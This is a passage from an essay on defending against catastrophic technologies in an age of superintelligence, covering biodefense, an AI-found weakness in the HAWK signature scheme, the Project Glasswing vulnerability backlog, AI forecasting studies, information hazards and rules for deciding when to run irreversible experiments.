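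None of these measures would be enough by itself against a germ that also spread through soil, water or food, but they would slow an airborne germ while researchers developed a vaccine. CGSR, a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported from a workshop that the technologies for a strong biological defense are "now largely available" but that nobody has combined them into a working system (CGSR 2026). More research would do little to get that system built.

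Preparation might also discourage attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a newer RAND report that treats public health preparedness as deterrence. This could work on a government that wants a military advantage, but would work less well on a cult that would be satisfied with partial success.

### HAWK: a flaw found before anyone relied on it

In computer security, AI has already found flaws faster than people can deal with them. In one recent case, the defense still came first.

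HAWK, a digital signature scheme for proving who sent a message, was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a model called Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The model discovered a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure, which cut the expected work of recovering a secret key in the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys were still impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to provide the intended security.

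Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026) reports that another cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. The designers had already known for weeks, so the 17-hour figure understates how long the decision took.

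The defense took little effort because nobody depended on HAWK. Its designers had nothing to manufacture or install, and other schemes were available. Replacing a method already in use is much slower. Researchers published a serious attack on SHA-1, a method for fingerprinting data, in 2005, but the major web browsers kept trusting certificates that relied on it until 2017.

Human researchers had also come close to breaking HAWK. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, as saying that three or four earlier attacks had nearly succeeded. Later that week, a human reached results similar to the AI's. If HAWK had had users, keeping the AI's attack secret would therefore not have protected them for long.

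Confirming a flaw can take longer than finding it. The same model found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic says the model found the attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and see whether it recovered a key. People could skip that month of checking if they trusted a superintelligence to check its own work, or if it supplied a proof that ordinary software could verify.

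### Glasswing: a head start and a long queue

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organizations early access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and these organizations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

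The head start was probably short. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A rival that stayed three months ahead of trend would therefore match Mythos Preview about four months later. Epoch AI found less evidence of a leap in finding flaws, because defenders had also started spending much more to find them. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data.

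Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, took longer than that. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 repairs (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if no more reports arrived. Anthropic's models had also listed almost 38,000 possible flaws, most of which no person had yet checked.

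The backlog probably looks worse than it is. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and more than 3,000 of the reports had no outside check, so some may be false alarms. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that highly. Garrity also found that Anthropic's records were inconsistent about the number of repairs. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, likewise thought there was "something fishy about the data." But they all agree that people have repaired only a small share of the flaws the models have found.

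Human maintainers, rather than AI, limited the speed of repairs. Anthropic says that a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average and that some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that used a publicly available model on their own code repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. They could change their own programs, whereas open-source repairs usually had to wait for volunteers.

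A repair also doesn't protect anyone until users install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that attackers exploit 28.3 percent of recorded flaws within 24 hours of disclosure. That figure is believable only as a share of the flaws that attackers use, since they ignore most recorded flaws. A user who waits a week to update may still be too late. Dividing a network into segments and requiring a second proof of identity at login both help even before a repair exists.

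### Why software may be an easy case

Software defenders have several advantages that other defenders lack. They can search a program for flaws using an attacker's methods without hurting anyone. They can copy a finished repair and send it over the internet at almost no cost. They can also undo a bad update, which is impossible with a vaccination. If Glasswing left thousands of flaws unrepaired despite these advantages, we should expect a longer delay when the repair is a vaccine or an air filter.

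Software attackers need no laboratory or rare materials, so their construction time in the earlier formula is close to zero. A biological attacker needs equipment and practice, which may give defenders months or years. Biological defenses also take longer than software defenses, and the exposure window depends on the difference between defense time and construction time. Biology is more worrying because a germ can kill people during that window, while most computer attacks do damage that people can repair.

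### What can wait for a superintelligence

If a superintelligence will be much better at defense than people, working on some defenses now may waste time. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. Their example is searching for new drugs by hand. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, the search will help only the people who need those drugs before the AI arrives.

They describe three main reasons not to leave a problem for later:

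1. The problem arises before a superintelligence can help with it.
2. An opportunity to solve it closes before then.
3. The people who need the superintelligence's help may not have access to it, or may not use it.

Opportunities can close because the work takes a long time, as with treaties and training, or because early rules tend to last. They can also close once people know who is winning. Two rival countries might agree to limit new weapons while each fears the other will get superintelligence first, but the winner would have much less reason to agree afterward.

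MacAskill and Moorhouse list destructive technologies among the problems that may arise too early to leave for later, but whether to prepare now depends on the technology. Engineered germs meet all three conditions for acting now, because AI that helps an attacker may exist before superintelligence does, factories and lamps take years to build, and a health ministry may not be allowed to use the newest models. Drone swarms mostly meet the second condition, since governments are setting rules for autonomous weapons now. Advanced nanotechnology will probably come late in a technology explosion, so MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing for it yet, though they would like a few people to build expertise.

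Most defenses also include some work that can wait and some that can't. In the earlier example, a superintelligence cuts a year of design to about five weeks, so doing the design now gains very little. Production takes three years, so it is worth starting at once if the product will be useful whatever the final design is. For germs, that means making respirators, cleaning indoor air and building vaccine factories that can switch between products, while leaving most of the search for particular vaccines until later. Some of this equipment might turn out to be unnecessary, for example if a superintelligence found a much better way to clean air, but the money spent on it would have bought protection in the meantime.

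Early work could also let the superintelligence help sooner. Governments could collect the medical data it would need and change rules that keep officials from using advanced AI. In the earlier example, if attackers can use the new tools as soon as they exist but a health agency has to wait six months for permission, the exposure window grows from 2.6 years to 3.1.

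## Which hazards a protector must foresee

To start on a defense early, a protector has to know what to prepare for. How much it must foresee depends on whether people could survive the first mistake.

| When the protector must recognize the hazard | When this applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first experiment | One accident would be final | Mirror bacteria, if they can spread through soil and wildlife |
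| Before other people can reach it | One misuse would be final | Instructions for a contagious germ that kills nearly everyone |
| After a first, limited harm | People can contain the damage | CFCs, which thinned the ozone layer |

Companies began selling CFCs around 1930. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production. Nobody needed to foresee the danger in 1930, because there was still time to act once it appeared. A protector could also keep the instructions for a deadly germ for years without harming anyone, as long as nobody else obtained them or worked them out. But if it worked with mirror bacteria, a mistake in its own laboratory could be fatal.

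Faster progress can turn a survivable hazard into one that requires foresight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that there would be no time for "slow trial and error." A product could reach the whole world before its first harms appeared.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason to doubt that anyone can have this kind of foresight. He was attacking theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict the course of history. As Mises Wire summarizes his argument, the growth of knowledge influences history, nobody can rationally predict the growth of knowledge, and so nobody can predict history. The second step matters most here. To predict a discovery in full, a person would have to describe it, and would then already have made it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of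 the wheel and, in explaining what a wheel is, invents it.

Popper thought machines had the same limitation, since no predictor can work out its own future results in advance. If he was right, the argument also applies to superintelligence.

But a protector may only need to know that an area of research is dangerous, without predicting a discovery in full. In 1992, chemists could see that mirror organisms would resist attack by normal life, although nobody knew how to make one. Popper conceded that people can still predict that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions," as quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on his argument. The warning about mirror life is a prediction of this kind, because it concerns what would happen if someone made a mirror bacterium.

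A protector could look for general warning signs, like the textures that might hint at the color of the balls in Bostrom's urn. It could be suspicious of anything that copies itself, releases far more energy than chemical reactions do, or creates conditions that don't occur in nature. These signs would miss some hazards. Glassmakers colored glass with uranium for decades before anyone discovered radioactivity in 1896, and they had no reason to suspect that the metal could destroy a city.

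Warning signs also produce false alarms. Suppose one line of research in 10,000 hides a fatal hazard, and the signs flag 99 percent of these lines but also 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of a million lines, a protector who abandoned every flagged line would give up about 10,000 harmless ones and still miss one that is fatal.

A protector can also make discoveries before anyone else does. If Popper's argument is right, it can't predict its own future results, but it can predict that others will eventually find what it has already found. This works well for hazards that become dangerous only when others discover them, provided the protector is ahead in every relevant field. It doesn't help with the protector's own first experiments, where it has to work out the result on paper first, as physicists worked out how a bomb would behave before building one. Popper's argument therefore matters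 most when only an experiment could reveal the hazard and that same experiment would cause the disaster.

### How well people and AI foresee such things

H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, 31 years before Hiroshima. But scientists did not describe nuclear winter until the early 1980s, when the superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads, and Bostrom notes that war planners largely ignored the possibility. People foresaw the weapon decades before they recognized one of the main ways it could kill. Cases like these are weak evidence, though, because people remember successful warnings and forget most of the false ones.

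Scored forecasts are more reliable evidence, but few of them look far ahead. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel judge the list. It found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, although about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had. These results cover only the innovations on the list, so they don't show how many important inventions Kahn and Wiener failed to imagine.

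A newer test, covering a shorter period, began in 2022, when 169 people made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Superforecasters had given AI about a 2 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts about 9 percent, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

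AI is now about as good as the best human forecasters at questions about current events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts in the comparison dated from 2024. Earlier claims of parity, such as the one in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), relied on questions whose answers were already known, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) points out that those answers can leak into the material the AI reads.

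Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids both problems by having people and AI systems forecast the same future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

These successes are weak evidence that a protector could foresee undiscovered hazards. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that AI forecasting skill varies greatly with the kind of question. Many ForecastBench questions also come with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price it was given. Nobody bets on a hazard that nobody has imagined,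 so a protector would have no such price to start from.

Predicting the results of experiments is closer to a protector's job. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models and a group of human experts on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models got 14 to 26 percent right, and the experts about 20 percent. But the experts could tell which of their predictions to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the results they considered least predictable without an experiment to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20 percent regardless of how predictable they rated the results. This matters for safety because a protector that knows it can't predict an experiment's result can decide not to run it.

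The models in that study are now out of date. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on changes to machine learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82 percent of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. Its predictions accounted for 49 percent of the variation in results, up from 35 percent when it reasoned only briefly, so longer reasoning replaced some experiments but far from all of them.

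Bansal and colleagues also found that every model underestimated the largest changes. Any sensible forecaster who is unsure will predict moderate results, and so will underestimate the most extreme ones. This can happen even when the predictions aren't too moderate overall. The paper's figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a bigger change, the actual change grew by only about 80 percent as much. A superintelligence would forecast much better than these models, but catastrophes are extreme results, so it would still tend to underestimate them wherever it remained uncertain.

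### When the search creates the danger

Looking for hazards can itself be dangerous, because true information can create risks when it spreads. Bostrom (2011) calls these risks information hazards in *Information Hazards*. Sometimes the details are dangerous, as with the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. *Types of information hazards*, which summarizes Bostrom's categories, explains that a general idea can also be dangerous without any details, and that drawing attention to known facts can increase risk.

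The virus-hunting program DEEP VZN shows how this can happen. The US Agency for International Development began the five-year, $125 million program in 2021 to prepare for natural outbreaks. It planned to find about 10,000 unknown viruses, work out which could cause pandemics, and publish their genomes, ranked by danger. But Esvelt (2021) told Congress that predicting pandemic viruses was the greatest immediate security risk in the life sciences, and wanted to delay identifying them until better defenses existed. U.S. Right to Know's *Could our nation's newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?* reports that in December 2021 White House officials suggested ending the program. The agency closed it early, in 2023.

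*Risk-Benefit Assessment of Pandemic Virus Identification* (2024), a thesis, proposes a mathematical way to weigh the lives that identifying pandemic viruses could save against the risks of accident and misuse. An example with invented numbers shows how identification can cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose a wild virus has a 0.1 percent chance each year of starting a pandemic, and that identifying it would let people halve the deaths. Suppose also that publishing its genome gives 10,000 people the means to make it, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in a given year. The yearly chance of a pandemic rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. Even with half as many deaths per pandemic, the expected number of deaths is about five and a half times what it would be if the virus had not been identified.

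A protector could search and keep the result secret. In this example, searching secretly is better than not searching if the chance of a leak is below 10 percent. But the protector would have to prepare the defense without revealing the virus, which might be difficult if thousands of people had to make and test a vaccine. It would also accumulate a list of the worst things it had found, and one theft could expose them all. Where possible, it should learn only that an area of research is dangerous and stop before it has a working recipe.

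Secrecy isn't always the safer choice. Kalra and colleagues consider secrecy about mirror life infeasible and destabilizing, because the materials and skills exist in many countries and secret work would make rivals suspicious. The scientists who warned about mirror life also couldn't have persuaded others to stop without explaining why. Openness makes more sense for mirror life than for a virus genome because a reader who learns of the danger still faces years of difficult laboratory work.

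### Ways to learn safely

Working out the theory first lets people study a danger without creating it, but it misses processes nobody knows about. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland correctly predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone. Their theory was good enough to justify action, even though it missed the most dramatic effect, the Antarctic ozone hole, which depends on reactions on icy polar clouds that nobody had recognized at the time.

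Simulations can handle systems too complicated to work out on paper, such as a new bacterium competing with thousands of species in a forest. But, like the Castle Bravo calculations, they don't account for anything their developers left out.

Small tests can reveal effects that theorists and programmers left out, but they miss rare and slow harms. If a drug fatally harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only a 26 percent chance of including any such death. If the harm takes 20 years to develop, a two-year trial won't reveal it, however many people it includes. For things that copy themselves, a small test may not be possible, since a single escaped copy could multiply and cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

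Researchers could run some tests far from Earth, for example in a sealed laboratory on the Moon. This would protect people from explosions and perhaps from runaway machines, as long as nothing came back on a spacecraft. But a lunar laboratory has no forests or oceans, so it would reveal little about how an organism would spread on Earth. It would also not protect anyone against vacuum decay.

Another approach is to advance in stages and stop to check the evidence after each one. At the National Academies workshop on mirror biology, one participant suggested that the mirror ribosome, which would build a mirror cell's proteins, might be a red line. Biochemists can already make proteins with a mixture of purified parts instead of a living cell. If a mirror version of the mixture could copy itself, putting it inside a membrane might produce something close to a mirror organism. Other participants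 thought major obstacles might remain even after a mirror ribosome was built.

Doing research in stages works poorly when danger appears suddenly between one stage and the next. Completing a stage also makes the next one easier for everyone else. A cautious laboratory that made a mirror ribosome and then stopped would have shown less cautious laboratories that it could be done, and perhaps how. A protector therefore has to choose a stopping point that leaves others a lot of work to do.

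### When to run an irreversible test

People who postpone a test can still run it later, but they can't undo a test that has destroyed the world. A simple rule that takes this into account is to wait if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the test would cause a catastrophe, and *s* is the chance that, if it would, waiting reveals the danger in time to prevent the catastrophe. *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, and *C* is the harm from the delay, including any other risks that the results would have reduced.

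Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 percent chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that they needed ten more years of study to settle the matter. Suppose instead that the study would detect 90 percent of real dangers, that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, and that the test is worth 5 units now but only 4 after the delay. Waiting prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000, or 9 units, and reduces the test's value by 1 unit, so it is clearly better. If the initial risk were only 0.01 percent, waiting would prevent an expected loss of 0.09 units, and testing now would be better.

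If the study found no danger, the remaining risk would be about 0.1 percent, for an expected loss of 1 unit. The benefit is 4 units, so the test should go ahead. But someone who cares about all future generations might put the loss from a catastrophe at a million units. The expected loss would then be about 1,000 units, and the test would be worthwhile only if the risk fell below 4 in a million. Bostrom makes a similar point in a footnote, asking why anyone who would wait ten years shouldn't wait permanently.

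Competition weakens the case for waiting. If there is an even chance that a rival will run the same test during the study, *s* falls from 90 to 45 percent and waiting saves only 4.5 units. The delay may also do more harm. If the leaders of the Manhattan Project had waited, they would have risked Nazi Germany getting the bomb first.

A superintelligence could greatly shorten the wait by doing ten years of study in a few months. A protector without rivals should therefore nearly always wait if more thought or harmless experiments could settle the question. If the only way to find out is to run the dangerous test, *s* is zero and waiting achieves nothing. The protector must then run the test at the present level of risk or never run it.

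### Defenses that need no forecast

Some defenses work against dangers that nobody has identified. *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a plan for dealing with engineered pandemics, aims to prevent nearly all infections while keeping food, water, power and law enforcement going. Stockpiles of food and fuel would help in an even wider range of disasters. Stockpiles fail if the danger outlasts them, as mirror bacteria in farmland might, or if people have stored the wrong things, such as respirators when crops are dying.

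A refuge, such as a sealed underground shelter, can protect a small group even if everyone outside dies. People have to be inside before the disaster starts, so the refuge needs a permanent crew. A two-week quarantine for new members can let in a germ that causes no symptoms and escapes detection for a month. A refuge also fails if an attacker knows where it is, or if the outside never becomes safe and the crew can't live indefinitely on what it grows and makes.

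Distant settlements give people several chances to survive. If ten settlements each have a 50 percent chance of surviving a disaster, and their fates are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about 0.1 percent. But if there is also a 5 percent chance of something that destroys them all, such as a swarm of machines that hunts down survivors, the chance of losing all ten rises to about 5 percent. Building more settlements would barely lower it. Settlements can also fail together if they all depend on one factory for medicines or spare parts.

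Limits on powerful equipment can prevent a disaster from starting. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. The companies could check their customers, and investigators would have records to search, even if nobody recognized a sequence as dangerous. Similar limits could cover large accelerators and automated laboratories. They wouldn't prevent someone from building a weapon out of glass, metal and a battery, and they might not stop a government that owned the equipment. They also become less effective as equipment gets smaller and cheaper, and a technology explosion would speed up that change.

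Shelters and limits on equipment partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Vacuum decay would destroy every shelter, but triggering it would probably take enormous machines that a protector could find and stop. Easily made nuclear weapons would need no special equipment, but remote settlements could survive them. Mirror bacteria are harder to guard against with either defense, because a well-equipped biology laboratory might eventually be enough to make them, and they could remain in the soil after a shelter ran out of food. A protector that relied on general defenses would still have to foresee hazards like mirror bacteria.
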